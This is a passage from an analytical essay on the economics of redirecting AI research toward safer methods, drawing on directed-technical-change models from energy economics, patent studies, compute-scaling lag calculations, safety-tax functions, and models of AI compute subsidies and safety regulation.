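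For a safety-favoring method, the slope of its curve therefore matters more than its penalty today. If the penalty is 10 and the method's curve is as steep as the dominant one's, the penalty will stay at 10 as budgets grow. Researchers can try to reduce it, but that would be hard, because all the scale-independent refinements that Gundlach and colleagues tested gave less than a tenfold gain combined, and developers of the dominant method will keep refining it too. If the safer method falls behind as the LSTM did, by 63 percent a year, the penalty will reach about 115 after five years. A subsidy that covered the difference would have to grow at the same rate, on top of the growth in budgets.

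The safer method's curve could also be the steeper one. Then the penalty would shrink as developers spent more, and the method would eventually win without help. Small trials could easily miss this. Ho and colleagues note that older designs can beat the Transformer on small budgets. A company has little reason to pay for a large run of a method that loses every small one, so outside money could make the most difference by funding such runs. It is also common for a method to do well only in small trials. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who worked on OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Cunningham and colleagues raise the possibility that researchers found methods suited to large budgets because they had large budgets.

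## Economic models of redirected research and their tests

The idea that budgets shape which methods researchers find is part of the theory of induced innovation, which holds that prices, market size and policy determine which technologies researchers improve. Economists have developed this theory most fully for energy, where they have asked whether a temporary subsidy can move researchers to a cleaner technology and keep them there after it ends.

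John Hicks suggested in 1932 that when one input becomes more expensive relative to another, inventors look for ways to use less of it, so a shortage of workers leads to labor-saving machines. In 1964, Charles Kennedy linked the direction of invention to each input's share of total costs. *Directed Technical Change and Environmental Economics* (Dechezleprêtre and Hémous, 2022) traces the modern version to Daron Acemoglu's papers from 1998 and 2002. In Acemoglu's model, inventors choose between tools for highly skilled workers and tools for less skilled ones. A shortage of skilled workers encourages inventors to make tools for them by raising the price of what they produce, but an abundance of skilled workers also encourages this because the market for their tools is larger. An abundant input can therefore attract more research than a scarce one.

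### The 2012 model of clean and dirty research

Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2012), in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, applied this reasoning to pollution. In their model, firms make a single final product from a clean input and a dirty one, such as wind and coal power. Workers and machines produce each input. There is a fixed number of scientists, and in each period every scientist chooses whether to improve machines for the clean input or the dirty one. A scientist who succeeds makes one machine better by a fixed percentage and collects the profit from it for one period. Later scientists build on the improved machine.

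The elasticity of substitution, ε, measures how strongly the two inputs compete. If the clean input becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to the dirty one, buyers raise the ratio of clean to dirty purchases by about ε percent. The inputs are substitutes if ε is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

Scientists go where the expected profit is higher. If they are equally likely to succeed in either field, the profit from clean research relative to dirty research is

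Π_c/Π_d = (p_c/p_d)^(1/(1−α)) × (L_c/L_d) × (A_c/A_d)

where p is the price of each input, L is the number of workers producing it, A is the average quality of its machines, and α measures how much machines contribute to production. The price effect draws research toward the more expensive input. The market-size effect draws it toward the input with more workers, who need more machines. The productivity effect draws it toward the field with better machines, because the same percentage improvement is worth more on a better machine.

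All three effects depend on the technology gap, A_c/A_d. Better machines make an input cheaper, and in equilibrium p_c/p_d = (A_c/A_d)^−(1−α). The price effect is therefore (A_c/A_d)^−1, which exactly cancels the productivity effect and leaves only market size. Firms buy the two inputs in the ratio (p_c/p_d)^−ε, which equals (A_c/A_d)^(ε(1−α)). Relative output per worker is (A_c/A_d)^(1−α). Dividing relative output by relative output per worker gives L_c/L_d, and so

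Π_c/Π_d = (A_c/A_d)^−φ, with φ = (1−α)(1−ε)

The example below leaves out the full equation's term for the size of the improvements that scientists make in the current period. Suppose α is 1/3 and clean machines are half as productive as dirty ones.

| | ε = 3 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity effect | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Price effect | 2 | 2 |
| Market-size effect | 0.40 | 0.016 |
| Profit of clean research relative to dirty | 40% | 1.6% |
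| Increase in clean research profits needed to draw level | 2.5-fold | 64-fold |
| Or: tax on the dirty input needed to draw level | 36% | 52% |

With ε = 10, firms treat the inputs as nearly interchangeable and buy almost only the cheaper one, so there is hardly any market for better clean machines. Without support, every scientist works on dirty machines. The gap between dirty and clean technology then widens, which makes clean research even less profitable in the next period. For a given gap, this path dependence is stronger when the inputs are closer substitutes.

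A subsidy that raises clean research profits by more than the amount in the table moves all the scientists to clean machines. Dirty machines then stop improving, and clean ones catch up in about 35 years at the 2 percent annual growth that Acemoglu and colleagues assume. After that, clean research is more profitable even without the subsidy. A tax on the dirty input can also redirect research, and it works better when the clean and dirty inputs are close substitutes, because the ratio of clean to dirty research profits rises with (1 + tax)^ε.

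Closer substitutes need a larger push only if the technology gap is the same. Nobody observes that gap directly, so Acemoglu and colleagues inferred it from how much of each kind of energy the world used from 2002 to 2006. Suppose that firms use a quarter as much of the clean input as of the dirty one. If ε, the elasticity of substitution, is 3, clean machines must be half as productive as dirty ones. If ε is 10, the inputs are closer substitutes, and firms would have dropped the clean one if its machines were that far behind. Clean machines must then be 81 percent as productive, and they could catch up in about 10 years. In the paper's simulations, the best research subsidy is smaller and shorter at ε = 10 than at ε = 3. A technology that already sells well against a close substitute is probably not far behind, while one that hardly sells may need a very large push.

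### When temporary support is enough

A temporary subsidy can redirect research permanently if ε is above 1. Stopping the growth of pollution can require a higher ε, because better clean machines make the economy richer, and a richer economy may buy more of the dirty input. Acemoglu and colleagues show that dirty production stops growing only if ε is at least 1/(1−α), which is 1.5 in the example. At ε = 1.2, dirty production would still grow by about 0.4 percent a year even if every scientist worked on clean machines, so governments would have to restrict it permanently. If ε is below 1, research drifts toward whichever field is behind, so a temporary subsidy has no lasting effect, and only an end to economic growth prevents disaster.

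Energy seems to be on the favorable side of these thresholds. Dechezleprêtre and Hémous cite two estimates between 2 and 3 for clean and dirty energy in general, and two above 3 for electricity. Even then, the subsidy has to last until the clean technology catches up, and the environment has to withstand the pollution in the meantime.

The result doesn't extend to add-ons, which make an existing technology cleaner without replacing it. In a variant of the 2012 model with no clean replacement, scientists make existing machines either more productive or less polluting. In that case, subsidies for research on reducing pollution must be permanent, and they slow growth by taking scientists away from work on productivity. Dechezleprêtre and Hémous reach a similar conclusion about "grey" innovation, such as power plants that burn less fuel. Most AI safeguards are add-ons too, so this theory gives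 no reason to expect a few years of funding to make them self-sustaining. Safeguards that customers want for their own sake may be an exception.

The hopeful result for substitutes depends on the assumption that the number of scientists is fixed, so a subsidy that draws them all into clean research also halts dirty research. Dechezleprêtre and Hémous warn that this assumption is not harmless. In the model, a field improves in proportion to the number of scientists working in it. If success is equally likely in both fields, the clean field falls further behind unless it has more than half of the scientists. A philanthropist who hired a few hundred new people to work on a safer technology, while thousands kept improving the dominant one, would not close the gap.

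A small field probably has an easier time in practice than in the model, since its first scientists can take the easiest problems and borrow ideas from the larger field. Dechezleprêtre and Hémous note that strong enough borrowing can eliminate path dependence. Some evidence does support the model's assumption that research budgets are limited. David Popp and Richard Newell found that large companies cut other research when they did more on new energy technologies.

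Delay is costly because dirty machines keep improving while governments wait, so each year of delay adds about a year to the catching up. Once the economy has switched, those improvements are worth little, especially if the inputs are close substitutes. Acemoglu and colleagues express the cost as an equivalent cut in consumption in every period:

| Delay | ε = 10, discount rate 0.1% | ε = 10, discount rate 1.5% | ε = 3, discount rate 0.1% | ε = 3, discount rate 1.5% |
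|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 8.50% | 0.69% | 2.30% | 0.04% |
| 30 years | 16.49% | 0.79% | 5.52% | 0.20% |

The discount rate, which is how much less a benefit counts for each year it is delayed, matters more here than the elasticity. The case for hurrying therefore depends heavily on how much weight people give to later generations.

A carbon tax alone could redirect research, but in one of the paper's simulations it would have to start 40 times higher than if research were also subsidized. The reason to subsidize research too is that inventors earn nothing from later inventions that build on theirs. Most of the benefit from improving a young technology comes from those later inventions, so companies undervalue work on it more than work on a mature one. Dechezleprêtre and Hémous describe a study of 1.3 million patents in which later patents cited low-carbon inventions 40 percent more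 than high-carbon ones. Inventions in other young fields, such as biotechnology, had about as much influence, so low-carbon inventions seem to be cited more because they are new rather than because they are clean.

One country may be able to make the switch on its own. In an earlier version of the model, Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2009) found that if the inputs are close enough substitutes, regulation in rich countries alone may prevent a global disaster. But in later models that Dechezleprêtre and Hémous review, a tax in one country can push dirty production abroad, where it enlarges the market for dirty research. Support for clean technology at home avoids this problem, because the country can then export clean goods, and other countries may learn from its methods.

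### Transitions without any support

In *Innovation-Led Transitions in Energy Supply* (2017; journal version 2024), Lemoine argues that permanent lock-in results from a special assumption. The price and productivity effects cancel exactly in the 2012 model only because it sets the elasticity of substitution between machines and the inputs they work with to 1. Lemoine lets this elasticity, σ, vary. In his model, machines such as steam engines turn a resource such as coal into useful energy. When σ is below 1, the machines and the resource are complements, so a better engine is of limited use without more coal.

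In that case, as engines improve, the price of the work they do falls sharply, and inventors can earn more by turning to a backward technology whose output is still scarce. If α is 1/3 and σ is 0.4, doubling the relative quality of a field's machines cuts the relative reward for improving them further by 37 percent, before any change in how much of each resource people use. At first, growing use of the leading resource can outweigh this drop in reward. But the better the machines already are, the less each improvement adds to resource use, so researchers eventually start to leave, and use of the resource shifts after they do. If σ is above 1, the leading technology stays locked in.

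Lemoine sets σ at 0.4 and finds that the world would move from coal to gas and then to renewables without any climate policy. But the move to renewables takes about two centuries, and warming passes 2°C in less than a century. People would also keep burning large amounts of fossil fuel after the move. In Lemoine's theory, early support could therefore still do a lot, but it would do so by speeding up a transition that was coming anyway.

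The value 0.4 comes from estimates of how readily whole economies substitute between energy and other inputs, which are only a rough guide to substitution between engines and coal. Lemoine also ran the model backward from 2015. It correctly identified coal as the main resource of the late twentieth century, whereas a version with σ = 1.5 wrongly identified gas. This supports treating the inputs as complements, but it is only one test over 50 years.

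Complementarity also changes which policy works best. In Lemoine's model, a temporary research subsidy immediately moves all research to renewables, but it can't eliminate fossil fuels, because even excellent wind turbines need more good sites. A tax on emissions is worth twice as much as the subsidy, and adding the subsidy lowers the best starting tax only from $132 to $122 per ton of carbon dioxide. Requiring a large enough minimum share of renewables is worth about as much as the subsidy. Requirements of 20 percent or more redirect research and start a transition, while smaller ones do little good. In a similar model of AI, computing power might correspond to coal.

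### Shale gas as a bridge

A partial improvement can also draw research away from a full replacement. Natural gas emits much less carbon than coal, so many people saw it as a bridge to clean energy. Between 2007 and 2018, new drilling methods raised American shale gas production more than twelvefold. Carbon emissions from American power plants peaked in 2007 and then fell. *Climate Change, Directed Innovation, and Energy Transition* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2024) points out that research on renewables fell too. Patent applications for renewables fell from 1.9 percent of all American applications in 2009 to 0.8 percent in 2016. Applications by American inventors for green electricity technologies, a category that includes nuclear power and biofuels, dropped from 2,955 to 860.

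To estimate the long-run effect, they extended the 2012 model to coal, gas and clean energy and fitted it to the American electricity sector. The boom lowers emissions by about 4.5 percent in the short run. But cheap gas also enlarges the market for better fossil-fuel power plants, so researchers leave renewables, and by 2100 emissions are 30 to 35 percent higher than without the boom. If policy had stayed as it was from 2006 to 2020, the country would have fallen into what the paper calls a fossil-fuel trap, in which the switch to clean energy never happens. The subsidies in the Inflation Reduction Act, the main American climate law of recent years, would avoid the trap if they were permanent, but Congress reduced many of them in 2025. With larger clean subsidies and higher carbon taxes, the boom would have been beneficial.

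The fall in patents is real, but its cause is less certain. France and Germany had the same decline from about 2010, though neither produced shale gas. Acemoglu and colleagues reply that European inventors sell to America and that gas became easier to get in Europe as well. But a worldwide cause, such as the collapse in solar panel prices in those years, could produce the same pattern. The forecast for 2100 also depends on the model's path dependence, which Lemoine's version would weaken.

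The comparison with gas applies only partly to AI safeguards. Gas displaced clean research by making fossil-fuel electricity cheaper, and a safeguard that only adds to the cost of today's AI would not displace research in this way. But a safeguard that persuaded hospitals or banks to buy AI systems they had avoided would enlarge the market for the dominant method and could draw researchers away from alternatives. Even a defensive technology can reduce research on alternatives. Dechezleprêtre and Hémous describe a model in which progress on technology that directly cools the planet leads companies to expect lower carbon taxes, so they do less clean research.

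### Evidence from patents

The models assume that researchers respond to prices, and many studies have tested this by counting patents. Popp's 2002 study, as Dechezleprêtre and Hémous summarize it, covered eleven energy technologies in the United States from 1970 to 1994, including solar panels, fuel cells and heat pumps. Popp compared each technology's share of successful patent applications with the price of energy. A 10 percent rise in the price increased the share by 0.3 to 0.6 percent at first and by about 3.5 percent in the long run. More than half of the response came within five years. But every technology faced the same national price, so Popp could not separate the effect of the price from the effects of other changes in the same years.

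Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2016), in *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, dealt with this problem by estimating a separate fuel price for each company. They collected car-industry patents from 80 countries and used each company's earlier patents to judge where it sold its products. A company with most of its patents in Germany is more exposed to German fuel taxes than one that patents mainly in the United States. They could then compare companies that faced different fuel prices in the same year.

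A 10 percent higher fuel price led to about 10 percent more patents on electric, hybrid and hydrogen engines and about 5 percent fewer on combustion engines. Patents that made combustion engines more efficient rose by about 3 percent. These effects are large and go in the directions the 2012 model predicts. Aghion and colleagues also found path dependence, since companies with more clean patents went on to produce more of them. This finding is harder to interpret, because a company's past work may lead it to keep patenting electric motors, or some lasting strength may explain both its earlier and later patents.

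Some of the best evidence comes from rules with sharp cutoffs. The European Union's carbon market covers only plants above a certain size, such as glassworks that can melt more than 20 tons a day. Raphael Calel and Antoine Dechezleprêtre compared companies that owned such plants with similar companies whose plants fell just short, and found that the carbon price raised low-carbon patenting by 30 percent. Sabrina Howell studied American energy research grants by comparing small companies that narrowly won one with those that narrowly missed out. The grants increased patenting in clean technologies but had no measurable effect in coal and gas, probably because companies in those fields could already raise money. Grants therefore seem to do the most where private money is scarce, which is encouraging for anyone funding an unpopular AI method.

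The kind of support matters too. A study of wealthy countries, cited by Dechezleprêtre and Hémous, found that general requirements to use renewable energy mostly encouraged patents in wind power, which was already close to competitive, while solar power needed its own subsidies. A general rule that rewarded safer AI might likewise help whichever method was closest to the market, even if a less developed one was safer.

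In *Directed Technical Change and Renewable Energies*, a working paper from a Swedish government agency, Baum, Lööf and colleagues (2026) tried to compare several kinds of support for solar power. They used about 7,000 patents from more than 2,000 companies in 12 European countries and estimated each company's exposure to national policies from where it held patents. Companies more exposed to research subsidies or high electricity prices filed more solar patents, while those more exposed to feed-in tariffs, which guarantee a price for solar electricity, filed fewer.

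This study is much weaker than the one on cars, and Baum and colleagues describe their results as associations. They report that a typical increase in exposure to solar research subsidies is associated with 0.10 more solar patents per company per year, but their coefficient and the spread of the data imply about 0.026. That would still more than double the average of 0.022. The feed-in tariff result is hard to trust because the summary statistics for tariffs are identical to those for companies' accumulated solar patents, which looks like a copying mistake. An earlier study of 19 European countries found that these tariffs increased solar patenting. Baum and colleagues also conclude that subsidies for fossil-fuel research crowd out solar inventions, but only some of their estimates show this.

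Patent counts have limits that better statistics cannot fix. Companies patent only a small share of their inventions, and a few patents are worth far more than the rest. A patent also does not show that a product became cheaper or better. Newell, Adam Jaffe and Robert Stavins avoided this problem in 1999 by studying the appliances on sale in American shops, and found that air conditioners became more energy-efficient after the oil price shocks of the 1970s. Few researchers have done the same. Patents would be an even poorer guide to AI, where researchers publish many methods freely and companies keep others secret.

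These studies measure how inventors respond while a high price or a subsidy is in place. The 2012 model also predicts that, after enough support, researchers will stay with the clean technology when the support ends. To test that, someone would have to follow the same companies after a government withdrew its subsidy and check whether the technology had caught up by then. A fall in patents would count against the model only if the technology had caught up before the subsidy ended.

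## The same models when computing power is the main input

In the 2012 model, a subsidy that moves every scientist to clean machines also stops progress on dirty ones. In AI, the dominant method would keep improving for some time even if all its researchers left, because developers could still train larger networks on more compute. But the developers of a safer method can buy compute too. If the safer method's safety penalty stays constant, it will reach every level of performance that the dominant method reaches, but later.

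### How far behind a safer method would be

The delay is easy to calculate, though the result is an illustration and not a forecast. Suppose that the compute behind the largest training runs grows g-fold a year, and that the safer method always needs k times as much compute as the dominant one. If developers can train a certain dominant system today, they can train its safer equivalent once budgets have grown k-fold. In years, that takes

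lag = ln k / ln g

Gundlach and colleagues took their figure of 4.1-fold yearly growth in training compute from Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models*, which covers 2010 to May 2024 and gives a 90 percent confidence interval of 3.7 to 4.6. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports 5-fold yearly growth for frontier language models since 2020. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year, so growth in training compute may eventually have to slow to about that rate.

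| Safety penalty (k) | Lag at g = 4.1 | Lag at g = 5 | Lag at g = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 months | 5 months | 9 months |
| 10 | 20 months | 17 months | 30 months |
| 100 | 39 months | 34 months | 60 months |

While budgets grow this fast, even a large penalty means a fairly short delay. A company six months ahead of its rivals could adopt a method with a penalty of 2 and still roughly match them. With a penalty of 10, it would need a lead of 20 months. If compute grew more slowly, the same penalty would mean a longer delay, and if compute stopped growing, a method with a constant penalty would never catch up by waiting.

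The table assumes that the safer method gets the largest budget available. A laboratory with a tenth of the leaders' compute and a penalty of 10 is behind by a factor of 100, or 39 months at 4.1-fold annual growth. The best system that a fixed budget can buy also falls about nine months further behind the leaders each year. According to Epoch AI, a dollar spent on AI chips buys about 49 percent more performance each year, while the leaders' compute grows fivefold.

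The final training run is also a small part of the cost of developing a method. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 10 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into final training runs and the other 90 percent went into experiments. If a safer method needed a similar ratio, the $17 million run in the earlier example would also require more than $150 million of experiments.

Waiting doesn't narrow the gap in running costs. If the safer system needs ten times as much compute per answer, its answers will still cost ten times as much as the dominant system's in five years. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests using the expensive system only for tasks that could lead to catastrophe. If it costs 100 times as much but handles 0.1 percent of a company's AI tasks, the total bill rises by about 10 percent. At 1 percent of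 tasks the bill roughly doubles, so the proposal only works if dangerous tasks are very rare and easy to recognize. The post argues that companies could arrange their work to make this true, much as they now let only a few trusted employees use the corporate bank account.

This arrangement would give the safer method a market before it could compete generally, though somebody would still have to pay to train it. In the 0.1 percent example, the method would account for about 9 percent of the compute the company used to run AI.

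### Penalties that grow or shrink

The penalty may not stay constant, as the LSTM's estimated slippage of 63 percent a year suggests. Suppose the penalty is proportional to C^δ, where C is the compute that developers spend on the dominant method. The lag then lengthens by δ years for every year that the dominant method advances. The LSTM's slippage corresponds to a δ of about 0.35. At that rate, a safer method with an initial penalty of 10 would start 20 months behind the dominant method. It would take 40 months to match the performance that the dominant method reached five years after the start, counting from when the dominant method reached it.

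Over a long enough period, δ matters more than the starting penalty. After ten years, a method with a starting penalty of only 2 that grew like the LSTM's would be about four years behind, while a method with a constant penalty of 100 would be a little over three years behind. If δ is negative, the penalty shrinks, but catching up can still take a long time. If computing power grows 4.1-fold a year, a penalty of 10 disappears in about 16 years when δ is −0.1 and in less than five when δ is −0.35.

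Greater use could also shrink the penalty. The learning rate is the percentage by which a cost falls each time cumulative use doubles. At a learning rate of 20 percent, a penalty of 10 becomes 8 after one doubling and 6.4 after two. Erasing it takes about ten doublings, or roughly 1,300 times the initial use. A method with few users can double its use cheaply at first, so early purchases look like a good investment.

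But the dominant method also improves with use. If both methods have the same learning rate, the penalty falls only when the safer method's cumulative use doubles more often than the dominant one's, and erasing a penalty of 10 takes about ten extra doublings. Suppose cumulative use of the dominant method grows 4.1-fold a year, which is about two doublings. To close the gap in five years, the safer method's cumulative use would have to double about four times a year, or grow 17-fold a year. By the end, it would be about 1.5 million times its starting level. A subsidy could pay for the early part of that growth, but most of the rest would have to come from paying customers.

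### Chips that help both methods

Cheaper solar cells make solar power more competitive with coal because they don't benefit coal plants. A safer AI method lacks this advantage because it and its rival usually run on the same chips and use many of the same algorithms, so both benefit when those improve. If the chips suit both methods equally well, cheaper compute leaves the penalty unchanged.

The 2012 model gives the same result because an improvement that raises the quality of both technologies by the same proportion does not change the direction of research. Only research specific to the safer method can narrow the gap. General improvements in algorithms still shorten the lag, since they act like faster growth in compute. If compute budgets grow 4.1-fold a year and such improvements also cut the compute that both methods need to a third each year, the lag for a tenfold compute penalty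 falls from 20 months to 11.

Cheaper compute can nevertheless make the penalty unimportant to some buyers. The earlier example compared a $1.7 million training run with a safer one at $17 million, a difference of $15.3 million. If chip performance per dollar keeps growing by 49 percent a year, they will cost about $230,000 and $2.3 million after five years. The penalty will still be a factor of 10, but the difference will be only $2.1 million. A hospital that wants to predict which patients will get worse has roughly the same task every year, so at some point the extra cost may matter less to it than having a model its doctors can check.

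Frontier companies, by contrast, keep attempting harder tasks. Epoch AI finds that the cost of training their models rises 3.5-fold a year, so if a safer method adds a fixed percentage to that cost, the extra cost would rise just as fast. Safer methods should therefore win most easily in jobs that do not get harder, but today's most powerful systems matter least in those jobs.

### Whether abundant compute shaped today's methods

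Most of the measured gains from better algorithms before 2023 came from methods whose advantage grows with compute. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues consider what this means for progress if compute stops growing. Researchers usually assume that

capability = A × T

where T is training compute and A is the efficiency of algorithms. Doubling either one then doubles capability. The appendix contrasts this with an extreme alternative:

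capability = min(A, T) × T

Here better algorithms help only while A is smaller than T. Suppose that T is 100. Raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising it to 1,000 adds nothing more until compute, T, also grows. If T rises to 1,000 as well, capability rises to 1,000,000.

Compute may not be the hard limit it appears to be if, as Cunningham and colleagues suggest, researchers found such methods only because budgets were growing. They ask why nobody has a design for superintelligence that needs only a big enough computer. One possible answer is that researchers short of compute have no reason to look for such a design and could not check that it worked. If compute stayed scarce, researchers might instead find methods that get more and more out of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

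Models of directed technical change can treat compute as the input. In Acemoglu's terms, abundant compute enlarges the market for methods that use a lot of it. By Hicks's older argument, a shortage of compute would turn researchers toward methods that use less of it. A government that limited the size of training runs, or taxed them, might therefore change what researchers discover as well as how quickly AI advances.

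A limit on computing power would not necessarily make researchers' discoveries safer. When compute is scarce, any method that saves it becomes more attractive, including better versions of the dominant one. A limit would help a safer method whose disadvantage grows with scale, because the disadvantage would stop growing. But if a safer method overtakes the dominant one only in very large runs, a limit would hurt it by preventing those runs. Before choosing a limit, a policymaker would need to know how quickly each method improves with more compute.

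Cunningham and colleagues suggest this as a possibility but do not test it. They still want to add directed technical change to their model. In the closest evidence they cite, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how easily AI companies can substitute researchers for experimental compute when relative prices change, but the results were inconclusive. A more direct test would check whether methods from groups with little compute have flatter curves than methods from the largest companies.

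### Safety costs that rise and fall with capability

Writers on AI safety often call the extra cost of making a system safe a safety tax or an alignment tax. The Effective Altruism Forum's reference page *Alignment tax* credits the researcher Paul Christiano with distinguishing two responses. People can find ways to pay the tax, for instance by agreeing that every company will pay it, or they can reduce it. They can reduce it by making existing methods easier to align with human intentions, or by advancing methods that are already easier to align, which is called differential technology development.

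Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *Safety tax functions*, lets the safety tax vary with the technology's capability. He defines the tax as the ratio of total spending on safety to total spending on capability, including research and the cost of applying its results, so a tax of 10 percent corresponds very roughly to a safety penalty of 1.1. The safety tax function gives the ratio needed to keep risk acceptable at each level of capability.

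Cotton-Barratt starts from two simple shapes for the tax. Some problems are "once-and-done", such as fires in buildings. Once builders find materials that resist fire, they can use them in much larger buildings at little extra cost, so the tax falls toward zero. Other problems are ongoing, such as computer security, where each advance in computing opens new ways to attack and defenders must keep spending. Most real problems mix the two. Error-correcting codes, for example, solved the problem of noisy signals but make every transmission slightly less efficient.

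He thinks the tax typically rises to a peak and then falls to a lower plateau. Weak technologies need little safety work, and fully mature ones need no more safety research, so developers pay only to apply what is already known. In between, they must pay for both research and application. He expects the peak for AI to come when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent, and he thinks its height matters most for whether rivals can coordinate. They should manage fairly easily if the tax never exceeds 0.1 percent, but they would need extraordinary cooperation if safety cost 1,000 times as much as capability at the peak. A peak is also harder to handle if it is sudden or long. The plateau matters too, because it gives competition more time to weaken an agreement.

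The plateau also determines whether support can be temporary. If the tax falls close to zero after the peak, a government can cover the tax through the peak and then stop paying. If the tax settles at 50 percent, companies will drop the safer practice as soon as the money ends, unless a law or their customers require it. Research that brings the peak forward to when budgets are smaller could also save a lot of money, because a 10 percent tax costs $10 million when a company spends $100 million on capability and $1 billion when it spends $10 billion.

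There is no sharp boundary between safe and unsafe, so Cotton-Barratt also draws a separate curve for each level of risk people might accept. For a well-understood problem, the curves lie close together, and extra safety comes mostly from redundancy. The curves for AI may lie far apart because nobody knows how hard the problem is, so the same spending could turn out to be far more than necessary or far too little.

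He gives no estimates for any of these curves, and he lists ways they oversimplify. A change in how developers build AI could make earlier safety work irrelevant. This is a particular danger for substitutes, since replacing the dominant method could waste what researchers have learned about making it safe. Some safety work may also be impossible until AI reaches a certain level, even if it is funded early.

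### Cheaper compute and targeted subsidies

The formal policy models mostly treat safety as something developers add to one technology, so they apply more directly to safeguards than to substitutes. They are still useful here because they show how competitors react when a government changes the price of compute or pays one competitor.

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers who race to build an advanced system. Each buys compute and divides it between performance and safety:

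performance = B × X_p^β

safety = A × X_s^α × performance^(−θ)

X_p and X_s are the compute spent on performance and safety, while A and B measure how productively the developer uses it. The exponents α and β describe how fast each use of compute produces results, and θ describes how much harder a more powerful system is to make safe. A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance, and "safety" means the odds that it avoids a disaster. In a disaster, every developer would lose the prize and suffer further losses.

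With identical developers, more expensive compute makes a disaster less likely if θ is greater than α/β, and more likely otherwise. Suppose that α and β are both 0.5, so the threshold is 1, and that a developer has a 90 percent chance of avoiding disaster. If the developer doubles both kinds of spending, that chance falls to 86 percent when θ is 2, because performance grows faster than safety, and rises to about 91 percent when θ is 0.5. Jensen and colleagues do not estimate θ for real systems. They mention one experiment in which helpful and harmless language models improved at similar rates as they grew, which is weak evidence for a policy on compute prices.

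Subsidizing one developer's compute can be harmful if the subsidy is small, because it intensifies the race. A very large subsidy can be beneficial because it puts the developer so far ahead that rivals practically cannot compete, and it can then spend its cheap compute on safety. This result depends on the prize for winning being fixed. If developers also want more powerful systems for their own sake, the favored one may spend the subsidy on performance.

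Which developer to subsidize depends on how the developers differ. When only the winner can cause a disaster, subsidizing a developer who thinks safety is difficult is better than subsidizing one who thinks it is trivial, if their beliefs differ enough. If the difference is smaller, helping the more cautious developer can make a disaster *more* likely, because its rival puts less effort into safety to keep up. If the developers differ instead in how bad they think a disaster would be, subsidizing the less worried one is often better. That developer then feels less pressure to race, and the more worried one will not give up much safety to catch up. Jensen and colleagues found these patterns by solving the model numerically for many sample values and did not prove them in general. Still, they suggest that giving cheap compute to the most safety-minded company may not help.

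Three models from late 2026 describe how a developer or its regulator might divide compute among research, safety and customers. They cover a hypothetical period that begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms top human experts at nearly everything. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), halving the share of compute that goes to capability research delays the end of the period by only 4.1 months. Compute doubles in six months, so growth soon makes up for the regulator's cut. For the same reason, a constant 5 percent share for safety provides twice as much compute after six months.

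*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that progress depends on the square root of research compute, so quadrupling it only doubles the pace. If that rule also held for each of two rival methods, a safer one with a hundredth of the compute would improve a tenth as fast as the dominant one. In the 2012 model, a field with a hundredth of the scientists would improve only a hundredth as fast. Diminishing returns thus make a small research program look more productive per unit of compute, but they do not let it catch up. How useful any such division of compute would be depends on how much safety each unit adds, which nobody knows. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) treats that amount as uncertain.

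### When safety rules backfire

A government can also require a minimum level of safety. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show that such a requirement can make AI less safe. In their model, one company builds a general-purpose system and a specialist adapts it, perhaps for hospitals. They agree on how to split the revenue, then each decides how much to contribute to safety. Revenue rises with the safety of the finished product, and each company's costs rise with the square of its contribution.

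In the simplest case, the cost and revenue constants are all 1 and the companies split the revenue equally. Without regulation, each company raises the product's safety by 0.25, for a total of 0.5. If the government requires the specialist's product to reach 0.4, the general-purpose company can contribute nothing, knowing that the specialist must meet the minimum alone. The product's safety then falls to 0.4. The general-purpose company's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.2, while the specialist's falls from 0.1875 to 0.04. With these numbers, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 can leave the product less safe than it would be without regulation.

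Rules for both companies avoid the problem. If the general-purpose system must reach a safety of 0.5 and the finished product 1, safety doubles and each company's profit rises by a third, to 0.25. Both would gain if each invested more, but neither can trust the other to do so without a rule. Laufer and colleagues prove that weak rules for the specialist alone can backfire in any one-attribute game of this kind with shared revenue. Their simulations show the same effect in some settings where the companies also choose performance.

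*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) finds no backfiring in a model with one AI provider and several competing firms that use its system. The firms could be travel agencies, for example, whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancellations. More safety training makes such accidents rarer, with diminishing returns that follow a scaling law. The firms bear the cost of accidents, and competition leads them to invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's total profit. The provider may invest too little because its fees capture only part of the benefit. The firms would collectively gain by paying it to do more, but each negotiates with it separately.

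In this model, minimum safety rules never reduce investment in safety, whether they apply to the provider or to the firms, but strict rules cut profits and might drive the provider out of the market. Fines for accidents increase safety investment. Subsidies work best when they go to whoever is doing the safety work, so they should go to the provider if the firms leave all of it to the provider. A subsidy to the firms raises total safety investment if they invest in safety themselves.

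Tsoy attributes the disagreement to Laufer and colleagues assuming quadratic costs and modelling competition and bargaining less directly. The timing of the deal between the companies probably matters too. In Laufer's model, the companies split the revenue before anyone invests, so the general-purpose company keeps its share even if it leaves all the safety work to the specialist. In Tsoy's model, the provider invests first and negotiates its fees afterwards, so it earns less if it has left costly work for its customers. Whether a weak rule backfires may therefore depend on AI companies' contracts, which a regulator could inspect.

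Tsoy's model excludes catastrophic risks and assumes that spending more on safety never makes a system less useful. That fits cases such as a chatbot giving bad legal advice, where the firm's own customers complain. But the assumption about usefulness leaves out the main reason a company would refuse to adopt a method with a safety penalty of 10.

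## Whether using a technology makes it cheaper

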